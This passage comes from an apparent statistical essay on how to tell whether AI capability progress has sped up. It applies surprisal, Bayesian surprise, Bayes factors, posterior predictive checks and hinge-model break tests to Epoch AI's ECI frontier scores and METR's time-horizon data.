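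Now suppose that an equally improbable score had come from a model released on 4 February 2024, the average date in the record. The baseline would have predicted 127.8, so a standardised gap of 4.8 would have meant a score of about 134.4. The surprisal would still have been 6.9 bits. But a point above the line at the average date raises the whole line without tilting it, so the slope would have stayed at 2.30 and the Bayesian surprise about the slope would have been exactly zero. Surprisal is therefore useful for judging whether the forecast failed, and Bayesian surprise for deciding whether to revise the estimated rate of progress.

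The result at the average date would still have changed beliefs about the level of the line, so a Bayesian surprise score has to name the quantity it covers. For level and slope together, with the scatter fixed, it is

Bayesian surprise = ½ (wz² − w − ln(1 − w))

where z is the standardised gap and w is the share of the forecast's variance that comes from uncertainty about the line. This gives 4.2 nats for o1-mini, where w is 35%, and 2.0 nats for the imagined result, where it is 17%. In other words, a result moves beliefs a lot when it is improbable and the line was still uncertain at that date.

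The score also depends on the direction of the divergence. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 measures of surprise and defines this one in the opposite direction, as the divergence of the prior from the posterior. Using that direction would raise o1-mini's score for the slope from 2.6 to 3.4 nats.

Itti and Baldi tested their measure on human attention by recording 10,192 rapid eye movements from eight people watching video clips. They used a simple model of early vision to score each part of the picture for surprise, and 72% of the movements went to places with above-average scores. The figure rose to 84% for places that all four viewers of a clip looked at at the same time. Surprise predicted gaze better than the five other measures they tried, including one based on outliers. This is good evidence that people respond to what the measure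 picks out, but it isn't evidence either way on whether the measure can detect a change in a trend.

No published work appears to apply Bayesian surprise to AI capability trends. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) uses Bayesian surprise to choose which hypotheses an AI system should investigate next. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes monitoring a deployed AI system by comparing its behaviour with a model's predictions. This is closer to surprisal, and it concerns a single system. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) distinguishes surprisal from Bayesian surprise in general terms.

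### Outlier, level shift or slope change

An observer can't tell from either score what kind of change has occurred. In 2026, two models performed well above the trends for cyber tasks tracked by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend. To narrow down the explanations, an observer has to write down what each one predicts and compare the predictions with the results.

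Suppose that something unusual did happen with o1-mini, and that an observer gives an outlier, a level shift and a slope change a one-third chance each. Each hypothesis also needs a prior for the size of the effect:

- For an outlier, the extra error in o1-mini's score comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points.
- For a level shift, the size of the jump comes from the same bell curve.
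- For a slope change, the new rate starts on 20 June 2024, the date of the last baseline point, and its difference from the old rate comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20 points a year.

With these priors, the typical effect on o1-mini's score is about five points under all three hypotheses. I set the scatter at 2 points instead of 1.24, because 1.24 comes from just five models and 2 is closer to the measurement error of recent record-holders. This increases the uncertainty about the old line in proportion.

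The observer then calculates the probability density of o1-mini's score under each hypothesis, which is 0.030 per point for an outlier, 0.030 for a level shift and 0.028 for a slope change. Multiplying these densities by the priors and rescaling the results to total 100% gives the first row of the table below. The observer updates the percentages in the same way for each later frontier point, and the last row includes o3 and o3-pro as well as GPT-5.

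| After the result for | Points above the old line | Outlier | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 7.4 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 12.9 | under 0.1% | 13% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 14.2 | under 0.1% | 19% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 18.7 | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

As in the invented quarterly series, the first result barely changes the observer's beliefs. The second almost rules out an outlier, because if o1-mini had been one, o1 should have scored about 130, and it scored 142.7. This assumes that the two errors are independent. If the benchmarks overstated the capabilities of reasoning models in general, the same error would affect o1 and every later reasoning model, and it would look like a level shift on the chart.

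Gemini 2.5 Pro then moves the percentages slightly back. After o1, a slope change predicted that the next excess would be about 20 points, and a level shift predicted about 10. The actual excess was 14.2. The level shift fell far behind the slope change only as the excess kept growing through the summer of 2025.

These percentages compare only the listed explanations, which leave out the obvious possibility that progress jumped and then continued at a faster rate. If the observer gives that combination the same prior as the others, it is about four times as probable as a slope change alone by the time of GPT-5. An observer who left it out would have reported 98% confidence in the slope change alone, which is only the second-best explanation. The best estimate for the combination is a jump of about 5 points followed by an extra 12 points a year.

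### Priors, room for change and overconfidence

Which hypothesis leads depends on the priors for the size of the change. The standard deviation of 20 points a year was large for a baseline rising at 2.3 points a year. An observer who expected smaller changes might have used 5. A level shift would then have led a slope change by 8 to 1 after o1-mini, by 12 to 1 after o1 and by 4 to 1 after Gemini 2.5 Pro. By GPT-5, a slope change would have led by about 6 to 1. Both observers would have ended up favouring a slope change, but they would have disagreed for at least half a year only because their priors differed.

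The same is true of the more basic question of whether anything changed at all. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a measure called *Bayes factor surprise*, which is the probability of the new result if a change has happened divided by its probability if none has. Taking a change to mean a jump with a standard deviation of 5 points, and leaving the scatter uncertain again, o1-mini's score had a density of 0.029 under a change and 0.0031 under no change. The ratio, B, is about 9.2. The probability of a change after the result is then

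mB / (1 + mB), with m = p / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of a change beforehand. An observer who started at 50% ends at 90%, one who started at 10% ends at 51%, and one who started at 1% ends at 9%. A vaguer alternative also weakens the evidence. If the jump could be ten times as large, with a standard deviation of 50 points, B falls to 2.5, because the change hypothesis has spread its bets over so many scores that never occurred.

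I don't think we should avoid the comparison just because it depends on priors. An observer who declares a new trend because of a high score is also using priors, just without stating them. But the analyst should fix in advance the priors and a few alternatives to them, along with the other rules.

A baseline can also be wrong because it assumes that the rate of progress never changes, as the straight line does. When o1-mini's score is added, the model can only change the line's slope, which becomes 5.1 points a year. That is too steep for the earlier scores and far too shallow for the reasoning models that followed. If the fit also re-estimates the scatter, the scatter rises from 1.2 points to 3.2. The model then treats much of the break as noise, which makes the next surprising result look less surprising.

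Modirshanechi and colleagues handle this by defining surprisal in two ways, one for a forecaster who ignores possible changes and one for a forecaster who allows for them. If the baseline includes a 10% chance of a jump like the one above, the tail probability of o1-mini's score doubles to about 1 in 60, and its surprisal falls from 6.9 to 5.9 bits. The lower surprisal doesn't mean there is less evidence of a change, because a result that fits a change well is less surprising to a forecaster who allows for changes and also raises the Bayes factor.

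Bayesian surprise can also miss real anomalies in long records, because each new observation shifts beliefs less as data accumulate (*Mutual Information Surprise*, 2025). With 100 evenly spaced points in the baseline instead of five, uncertainty about the line would account for only 4% of the forecast's variance. A result with the same standardised gap as o1-mini's would then produce less than half a nat of surprise about the line, compared with 4.2 nats with five points. The longer progress has followed one trend, the less a model that assumes a permanent trend will react when it ends. Giving the model an explicit probability of a change in trend fixes this, because a surprising result can then raise that probability even if it barely alters the estimated slope.

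The most harmful error is overconfidence about the scatter. If the analyst treats the scatter as known, the Bayes factor for o1-mini rises from 9.2 to about 12,000. The cautious observer who started at 1% would then end at 99% instead of 9%, from the same score and five-point baseline. Allowing a 10% chance of a jump also limits the harm here, cutting the surprisal under the bell curve from 20.5 bits to 7.0.

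A baseline can be overconfident even when the analyst uses the right formula. Suppose the record had started in 2024, without GPT-4. The remaining four scores rise by 11.5 points a year, five times as fast as when GPT-4 is included, and the forecast for o1-mini goes up to 132.6. The model is then only four months ahead of trend instead of 39. Yet its surprisal increases from 6.9 bits to 10.1, because the four scores happen to lie within about a tenth of a point of their line, so the formula estimates almost no scatter between models. That estimate is too low. The 90% intervals on three of the scores are about six or seven points wide (the fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is fixed by definition), so such a close fit must be partly luck.

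Epoch AI's own interval may err in the other direction. For mid-September 2024, its 90% prediction interval for non-reasoning models runs from 127.4 to 137.8. That range includes o1-mini, so by this standard the first reasoning model was a high but unremarkable result for the old trend. The interval is wide partly because it allows for measurement error, which the five-point baseline captures only through the scatter of the scores. It also reflects hindsight, because the five non-reasoning records set after o1-mini's release raised the centre of the forecast from 129.2 to about 132.7.

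## Checking the baseline model before trusting its scores

A high surprisal can mean that the trend has changed or that the baseline never described it well. A fitted line that is too shallow can make an ordinary model look exceptional, while an overestimate of the scatter can make a real break look like noise. An analyst should therefore check whether the baseline could plausibly have produced the historical data before using it to judge a new model.

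Fitting the baseline doesn't test whether scores really scatter around a straight line. Bayes' theorem gives the most credible line and scatter assuming that they do, and the estimates can be precise even if they don't. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, therefore recommended criticising a model before drawing conclusions from its parameters. They worked out what data the model would generate and checked whether the real data would be unusual among them. They preferred to check particular features, because an overall check doesn't show how the model fails.

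Bailey and Box generated the comparison data from the prior. *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (Rubin, 1984) used the posterior instead. *Posterior Predictive Checks* (Blei, 2011) summarises the resulting question as what we should expect to see if someone repeated the same study. *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) developed Rubin's approach into a general procedure that needs little more than simulation.

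### Simulating alternative histories

Suppose that in September 2026 an analyst uses one straight line as the baseline for all 18 frontier points from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. With Epoch AI's scores, the line rises 13.6 points a year and the scatter around it is 3.2 points. A posterior predictive check of this baseline has four steps:

1. Draw a level, a slope and a scatter at random from the posterior. One draw might be a line that rises 12.9 points a year, with a scatter of 3.6 points.
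2. Simulate a replicated history. For each of the 18 real release dates, take the height of the drawn line and add a random error of the drawn size.
3. Compute a *test quantity*, T, from the simulated history. This is a number that summarises one feature, such as the largest distance between a score and the fitted line.
4. Repeat the first three steps several thousand times, and find the share of simulated histories in which T is at least as large as in the real one.

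That share is the *posterior predictive p-value*:

p = Pr[T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y]

where y stands for the real scores and y_rep for the simulated ones. A small p means that the baseline rarely produces a history like the real one in this respect. Gelman and colleagues also recommend plotting the simulated values of T next to the real one, because a plot shows how large the misfit is as well as how rare.

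The analyst should choose test quantities that match the ways a trend line can be wrong. Four are useful for capability trends:

| Test quantity | A large value suggests | Real history | Simulated histories at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance from the fitted line | An outlier, or a bend in the trend | 9.3 points (GPT-4) | About 11% |
| Longest run on one side of the line | A curved trend | 5 frontier points | At most 42% |
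| Slope of the last nine points minus slope of the first nine | Faster progress | 4.5 points a year | About 14% |
| Longest gap between frontier points | A stall | 352 days (GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus) | About 6% |

The probability given for the longest run is the chance of getting five or more identical results in a row in 18 tosses of a fair coin. Long runs are rarer around a fitted line than in coin tosses, because fitting puts the line through the middle of the points. The 6% for the longest gap comes from a second model, because the baseline takes the release dates as given. In this second model, frontier points arrive at random at a constant rate, with their number and the first and last dates held fixed.

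The checks missed how poorly the baseline fits the history. None of the four results falls below the usual 5% threshold, so the analyst would probably keep the baseline. But two separate lines, one for the five points up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one for the 13 reasoning models, fit the same history with a scatter of only 1.2 points, while the baseline's scatter is nearly three times as large.

### Using the data twice

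The checks missed the bend in the trend because every simulation used the scatter estimated from the real history. The bend inflated that estimate, so the simulated histories looked as scattered as the real one.

Adding o1-mini to the fit before checking its score, for example, moves the line towards that score and increases the estimated scatter. This raises the tail probability from 0.8% (1 in 120) to 13% and lowers the surprisal from 6.9 bits to 2.9.

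Statisticians call such p-values *conservative*. If a p-value is calibrated, a correct model produces a value below 5% in 5% of cases, below 10% in 10% of cases, and so on. Posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around 50% instead, so small ones are rarer than they should be. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005) give an extreme example in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*. An analyst estimates the mean of bell-shaped data and uses the distance between the sample average and the true mean as the test quantity. With a very vague prior or a very large sample, the p-value is about 50% whatever the data are. They warn that 28% can be extremely surprising in one problem, while 6% is unremarkable in another.

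However, posterior predictive p-values aren't always conservative. *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) shows that a correct model can produce p-values below a threshold up to twice as often as the threshold implies, so an analyst can't assume that a small p-value is always stronger evidence than its value suggests.

Defenders of the method reply that the p-value needs no calibration because, as *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) explains, it already has a direct meaning. About 11% of simulated histories contain a point as far from the line as GPT-4, whatever the p-value's long-run behaviour. Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, notes that the clustering of p-values can even be desirable, since it can reflect a vague prior's ability to give accurate predictions after the data are included. This is a good defence for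 someone who wants to know whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, but it is weaker for someone watching for a change in a trend, because a check that models rarely fail will also miss real changes.

### Ways to make the check stricter

The easiest remedy is to divide each distance from the line by the estimated scatter. GPT-4 is 9.3 points from the line, which is 2.9 times the estimated scatter. If the analyst re-estimates the scatter from each simulated history, fewer than 1% of the histories contain a ratio of 2.9 or more, whereas 11% contain a distance of 9.3 points or more. Many of the large distances in the simulations came from draws with a large scatter, and dividing by the scatter corrects for this. Statisticians call a quantity *pivotal* if its distribution doesn't depend on the unknown parameters, and pivotal quantities give calibrated p-values.

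*Prior predictive checks*, which Bailey and Box used, avoid using the data twice by simulating from the prior. But they test the prior as much as the trend. Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with 100 readings that follow a bell curve, with an average of 5.1 and a maximum of 8.1. Their prior for the mean allowed anything between −100,000 and 100,000. In a posterior predictive check, the maximum is unremarkable, with a p-value of 15%. In a prior predictive check, it is far too small, because most simulated data sets contain readings in the tens of thousands. A vague prior on the slope of a capability trend would cause the same problem, so an analyst would need to choose a realistic range of slopes before seeing the scores.

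A more direct solution is to fit the baseline to part of the record and check it against the *held-out data*. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) tested this on a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients. With looser priors, the model began to fit noise and its coefficient estimates got worse. The held-out check rejected the overfitted models, while the posterior predictive check accepted them.

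With only 18 points, holding some out leaves few to fit the model. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) points out that fitting a model to less data may make the check less able to detect errors. The choice of which points to hold out also matters. A line through the first nine frontier points predicts an average of 150.9 for the last nine, and the actual average was 155.0. If the baseline were correct, a gap at least that large would occur about 17% of the time, so the baseline passes. But the first nine points already contain the bend, which makes the line steep and the forecast very uncertain.

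Moran and colleagues assume that the held-out data come from the same population as the rest, but in a time series this assumption fails if progress speeds up. If the line then predicts the latest results badly, we can't tell whether it was badly chosen or was a good line that has stopped applying. Holding out scattered points from the middle of the record is a better test of the line's shape, while holding out the latest points is a better test of its forecasts. The surprisal of a new model also tests the line's forecasts.

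A third option is to calibrate the p-value after computing it. Hjort and colleagues simulate many data sets from the prior and the model, compute a posterior predictive p-value for each, and find the share that are no larger than the real one. If the real p-value is 0.28 and only 2% of the simulated ones are that small, the calibrated p-value is 0.02. This can require a simulation inside a simulation, and the result depends on the prior even when the original p-value hardly does. Calibration corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't necessarily make the check better at detecting a wrong model. In one setting that Moran and colleagues analysed, calibrated checks failed to reject a wrong model even with unlimited data, while the held-out check was certain to reject it.

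Pivotal test quantities are a sensible first choice for a record as short as the ECI frontier, because they don't require holding out any data. The analyst can then use each new model as held-out data, as long as they don't update the baseline until after scoring that model.

### What a failed check leaves open

The single-line baseline fails the check that uses the pivotal version of the largest distance, and GPT-4 is the point that causes the failure. A single straight line cannot fit every part of a record whose slope changes, and GPT-4 stands out because it is nearly a year older than the next point. The failure therefore doesn't show that the trend broke in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, 18 months before the first reasoning models.

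The failure doesn't show the cause either. Without GPT-4, a single line rising 15.8 points a year fits the other 17 frontier points with a scatter of 1.4 points, almost as well as two lines fit all 18. That line implies a score of about 112 for March 2023, while GPT-4 scored 126. Measurement error probably doesn't explain the gap, since the low end of GPT-4's 90% interval is 121. Progress may have been slow until mid-2024 and then sped up, or GPT-4 may have been far above a trend that didn't change. It is hard to distinguish these explanations from frontier points alone because only GPT-4 is from 2023, so earlier results would help.

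The baseline model can fail a check for reasons unrelated to the pace of progress. Every frontier point is higher than the last by definition, so the real history rises at all 17 steps. Fewer than one in 500 histories simulated from the single line rise at every step, because simulated scores can also drop. The model would therefore clearly fail a check that counted downward steps. The right fix would be to simulate every release and keep only the records, leaving the slope unchanged.

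Gelman and colleagues argue that a failed check is useful even when the analyst has no better model to offer, just as a customer can refuse a defective product even if it is the only one in the shop. David Draper replied in a comment published with their paper that every choice of test quantity implies some alternative. For example, an analyst who compares the slopes of two halves of the data already has an acceleration in mind. An analyst can stop using a baseline without knowing what went wrong, but to date a change they need a model that treats the date as an unknown. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024 based on a model of this kind.

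### Judging baselines by their forecasts

An analyst with several possible baselines can also compare how well each would have predicted later results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this for four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from version 2 of the coding benchmark WeirdML. For the ECI, the researchers added a score for GPT-3.5, which extends the record back to March 2022.

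They fitted eight curves to each measure:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line with at most one bend, at a date chosen by the fitting program
- five curves that steepen over time, from a line with a small logarithmic term, through quadratic, power-law and exponential growth, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date

A curve with more parameters will usually fit past data better, so Epoch AI scored the curves only on results that they hadn't been fitted to. The method, *expanding-window validation*, starts with an early part of the record. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. The researchers fitted every curve to the models in the window, predicted the later ones, and recorded the errors. They then added the next model to the window and repeated the process until the data ran out. Each curve's score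 is its root mean square error:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted score − actual score)²)

Squaring the errors makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The researchers chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead, which is long enough to be a real forecast and still leaves a reasonable number of tests in a record of a few years.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line fitted to data from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across these three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The result held whether the researchers used frontier points, the main numbered releases of three labs, or either of two daily series made from the frontier points. But on any single measure, several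 of the steepening curves also predicted well, so the study can't establish a precise growth rate.

The comparison probably makes the winning curve look better than it should, since Epoch AI separated out the reasoning models after seeing how they had performed. A forecaster in June 2024 didn't know that such models were coming or how fast they would improve. The name "reasoning models" is also imprecise, because over the same few months labs began to use more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The study can't separate the effects of these changes.

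Ranking curves by their forecasting record doesn't show that the best one is good enough. If all eight curves are poor, the top-ranked one is too, and its prediction intervals could be far too narrow. Surprise scores depend heavily on those intervals, so an analyst who picks a baseline by its forecasting record still needs to run predictive checks on it.

Epoch AI tested how secure each ranking was with a *leave-one-out* analysis. The researchers identified the curve with the lowest six-month error, then removed each model in turn and ranked the curves again. For the daily series, they removed blocks covering 10% of the record instead. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves. With 20 models or fewer, beating it in one trial is enough.

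Epoch AI calls this technique approximate and says it isn't a formal statistical test. Removing one model shows whether the ranking depends on that model, but all the other data stay the same, so the results vary much less than they would if history were rerun. The 5% is only a cut-off for entering the set, and doesn't mean that the set has a 95% chance of containing the best curve.

The WeirdML index showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests the benchmark's unusual limits may be responsible. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such conditions. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis had little power to detect a break. The first window for WeirdML ended in January 2025, four months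 after o1-mini came out, so every test forecast started after reasoning models had arrived. The result is therefore weak evidence that WeirdML progress continued at its old pace.

The three measures that did accelerate focus on programming and mathematics. Labs have deliberately worked on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to verify. A baseline that passes every check on the ECI may therefore be a poor guide to progress in other kinds of work.

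## Finding and dating a break in past results

An analyst can date a change in the trend by fitting a line with one bend and finding the date at which the bend fits best. Epoch AI did this in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, using ECI scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Seventeen of these models were on the frontier, from DeepMind's Gopher at 104.0 to Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0. The best date for the bend was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

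### Fitting a line with a hinge

The model is

y = a + b·t + c·(t − τ)₊

where y is the score, t is the release date in years and τ is the date of the bend. The term (t − τ)₊ is zero before τ and equals t − τ afterwards, so the slope is b before the bend and b + c after it. The two segments always meet at τ, like the halves of a hinge. Finding the break takes three steps:

1. Pick a candidate date, fit a, b and c by least squares, and record the residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the line.
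2. Repeat this for every candidate date. Epoch AI tried 5,000, ignoring the earliest and latest tenths of the record, where one segment would rest on only a model or two.
3. Keep the date with the smallest RSS and compare that fit with a single straight line.

Climate scientists use the same method. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) dates the start of faster global warming to about 2014, using monthly data with at least 60 observations on each side of the bend. The ECI record has only six frontier points before April 2024 and 11 after.

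### Whether the bend is worth two more parameters

The bend cuts the RSS from 237 to 138. Some improvement is inevitable, because a line that can bend always fits at least as well as one that can't. Information criteria correct for this by adding a penalty for each fitted parameter. The two most common are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

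BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of parameters. Lower values are better. A straight line has two parameters, and the hinge adds two more, the change in slope and its date.

| Model | RSS | k | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 237 | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Hinge | 138 | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The hinge has a lower AIC and a lower BIC than the straight line. Halving the difference in AIC and taking the exponential gives an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the hinge, though the usual correction for small samples would reduce that to about 4. The same calculation with BIC gives an approximate Bayes factor of 5.7, so the scores are about 5.7 times as probable under the hinge as under the straight line.

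A Bayes factor of 5.7 isn't enough to convince a sceptic. An observer who thought a break had a 10% chance starts with odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 5.7 gives odds of 0.63 to 1, or a probability of about 39%. An observer who started at 50% ends at 85%.

Epoch AI also drew 2,000 new data sets from the 17 points, with replacement. The hinge scored better than the straight line on AIC in 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one or two models, but weaker evidence that the break is real, because every resample comes from the same historical data.

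### What searching for the date costs

The traditional test for a break compares the improvement in fit with the remaining scatter:

F = (RSS of line − RSS of hinge) / (RSS of hinge / (n − 3))

For the ECI record, F is 10.0. If an analyst had chosen 8 April 2024 before seeing the data, chance alone would produce an F that large about 0.7% of the time. But the method found this date by testing thousands and keeping the one with the largest F, and the largest of many values is usually high even when nothing has changed.

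In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the distribution of the largest F from a search over break dates. In a large sample with one coefficient that might change, searching raises the 5% threshold from 3.8, the value for a date chosen in advance, to nearly 9. For the 17 release dates in the ECI record, it raises the threshold from 4.6 to about 9.4, and the chance of finding an F of at least 10 is about 4% instead of 0.7%. The April 2024 break therefore only just passes the 5% threshold. This calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, which isn't true of frontier points.

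Skipping the test and just comparing the slopes is worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulated histories with no acceleration, fitted a hinge to each, and flagged a break whenever the second slope was steep enough compared with the first. The false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. On the real scores, the same procedure also put the bend in April 2024, with a slope ratio of 1.95, just short of the factor of two the paper was looking for.

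A long record may contain several breaks. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron showed in 1998 how to find the best set of dates for any given number of breaks, and how to test whether one more break improves the fit by more than chance would. Penalised methods choose the number and the dates together by minimising

total cost = Σ (misfit of each segment) + β × (number of breaks)

With a small penalty β the method finds a break at every small fluctuation, and with a large one it finds none. The best-known algorithm for finding the breaks is PELT ("pruned exact linear time"), which Rebecca Killick, Paul Fearnhead and Idris Eckley published in 2012. It works through the record in order and, at each point, finds the best date for the most recent break, reusing the best solution it already has for everything before that date. It also discards dates that can no longer be part of the best solution, which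 makes it fast enough for records with many thousands of points.

Speed doesn't matter with 17 points, but a second bend is hard to establish. Under BIC, it would have to cut the RSS by another 28%, from 138 to 99, to justify two more parameters. Standard PELT also fits each segment separately, so each one needs several points. A second break in late 2025, such as the one in Anthropic's own index, would have only one or two of these frontier points after it.

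### How precisely the data fix the date

Epoch AI calculated 90% intervals by resampling the models and refitting the hinge each time:

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

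The interval for the date covers 17 months. Refitting the 17 scores with the bend at other dates shows why:

| Date of the bend | Slope before | Slope after | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 (GPT-4) | 7.7 | 12.4 | 216 |
| 29 February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) | 8.1 | 15.2 | 141 |
| 8 April 2024 (best fit) | 8.3 | 15.5 | 138 |
| 24 May 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.6 | 15.8 | 141 |
| 12 September 2024 (o1-mini) | 9.1 | 16.8 | 159 |
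| 17 December 2024 (o1) | 9.6 | 17.8 | 181 |

Moving the bend six weeks earlier or later barely changes the fit. The slope ratio stays between 1.8 and 1.9 for every date in the table from February to December 2024, so the estimated speed-up hardly depends on the date chosen. The release of the first reasoning models in September is also a reasonable date, although it lies 24 days outside the 90% interval. An analyst who had fixed that date in advance would have one parameter fewer and a BIC of 46.5, slightly better than the 47.0 for the best-fitting date.

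GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, the longest lead of any model according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The frontier has no new points during that time, so an analyst can only infer a change in that year from later models.

The dates of individual scores matter too. The data behind the April 2024 break list Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024. Epoch AI's September 2026 data list two versions, one from May that scored 127.2 and one from late September that scored 132.7. The earlier analysis therefore probably gave the May release the September version's score. Removing that entry makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet a frontier point, moves the best date for the break to 13 May, and doubles the Bayes factor to about 11, which would take the sceptic who started at 10% to 55%.

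A hinge can also give a misleading date because its two segments have to meet. Epoch AI's September 2026 lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which rise 14 and 6 points a year, don't have to meet, and fitting them required no search for a break date. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before anyone could use a reasoning model. If progress jumped in September and then continued at a faster rate, a hinge fitted to it would tend to bend too early. The hinge's April date may therefore reflect a jump that happened in September.

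### METR's revised doubling times

METR first saw signs of a speed-up in 2024 while preparing its original paper, but didn't trust them. Kwa and colleagues initially found that the time horizon doubled about every six months for models from 2023 onwards, but about every three months for models from 2024 alone. Because the estimate depended so heavily on the starting date, they wrote very short tasks to measure models back to GPT-2. The longer record gave a doubling time of 212 days, close to the 191 days for models since 2023. They reported that the trend might have sped up in 2024, but that the difference was hard to distinguish from noise. The peer-reviewed version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, still said only that the trend "may have accelerated".

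Collecting more early data gives a more reliable slope but makes a recent break harder to see, because the last year of results barely changes a line fitted to six years.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170 and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The doubling times, in days, were:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
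| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The same models since 2023 seem to have improved about a quarter faster when measured on the new tasks than on the old ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for the later GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. It also timed humans on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the other times.

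Still, on both sets of tasks, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later, as it would if progress had sped up. The table isn't a proper test for a break, because its rows share most of their models and choosing a starting date is another way of searching for a break. Epoch AI fitted a hinge to METR's older data and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which was smaller than the one in the ECI and came six months later.

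Later results fit the faster trend better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. At one doubling every 196 days, the frontier horizon would have reached about nine hours by early April 2026. At one every 89 days, it would have reached about 15 hours. Globaia, summarising METR's results, gives roughly 17 hours for April, slightly beyond the range METR can measure reliably.

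### A curve instead of a bend

A test for a break can reject a straight line even if no break happened. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) shows that if the true trend curves steadily upwards, splitting it into two lines always improves the fit by a substantial fraction. The F statistic then keeps growing as the record gets longer, until the test rejects the straight line. A large F is therefore evidence against constant progress, but an analyst needs a separate comparison to tell a sudden break from a steady curve.

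Epoch AI left that comparison for later work. Fitting a quadratic curve to the same 17 points gives an AIC of 46.1 and a BIC of 48.6, both between those of the straight line and the hinge. The Bayes factor for the hinge over the curve is only about 2.

The five records after November 2025 provide a fairer test, because none of them influenced the fits. The table compares their scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 data with what each model would have predicted:

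| Model | Score | Straight line | Quadratic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 155.1 | 151.5 | 154.9 | 155.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 156.2 | 153.2 | 157.5 | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 158.6 | 154.0 | 158.8 | 158.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.7 | 155.5 | 161.1 | 160.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 156.9 | 163.4 | 162.9 |

The straight line is too low every time, with a typical error of 4.7 points, while the quadratic and the hinge are typically off by less than one point. So the sceptic who was at 39% in December 2025 should by now accept that progress sped up, but these results can't show whether it sped up suddenly or gradually. The quadratic's and the hinge's predictions differ more as time passes. At the end of August 2026 the hinge predicted 166.4 and the quadratic 167.5, while the record was still Fable 5's 162.5. That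 counts slightly more against the quadratic, though the frontier is often below trend just before a new record.

### A jump, or two kinds of model

The September 2026 data also make it possible to compare a hinge with a jump followed by a new slope. Fitted to the 18 frontier points from GPT-4 to Fable 5, the alternatives come out as follows:

| Model | k | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 167 | 45.8 |
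| Quadratic | 3 | 89 | 37.5 |
| Hinge | 4 | 31 | 21.3 |
| Jump and new slope at o1-mini | 5 | 19 | 15.7 |

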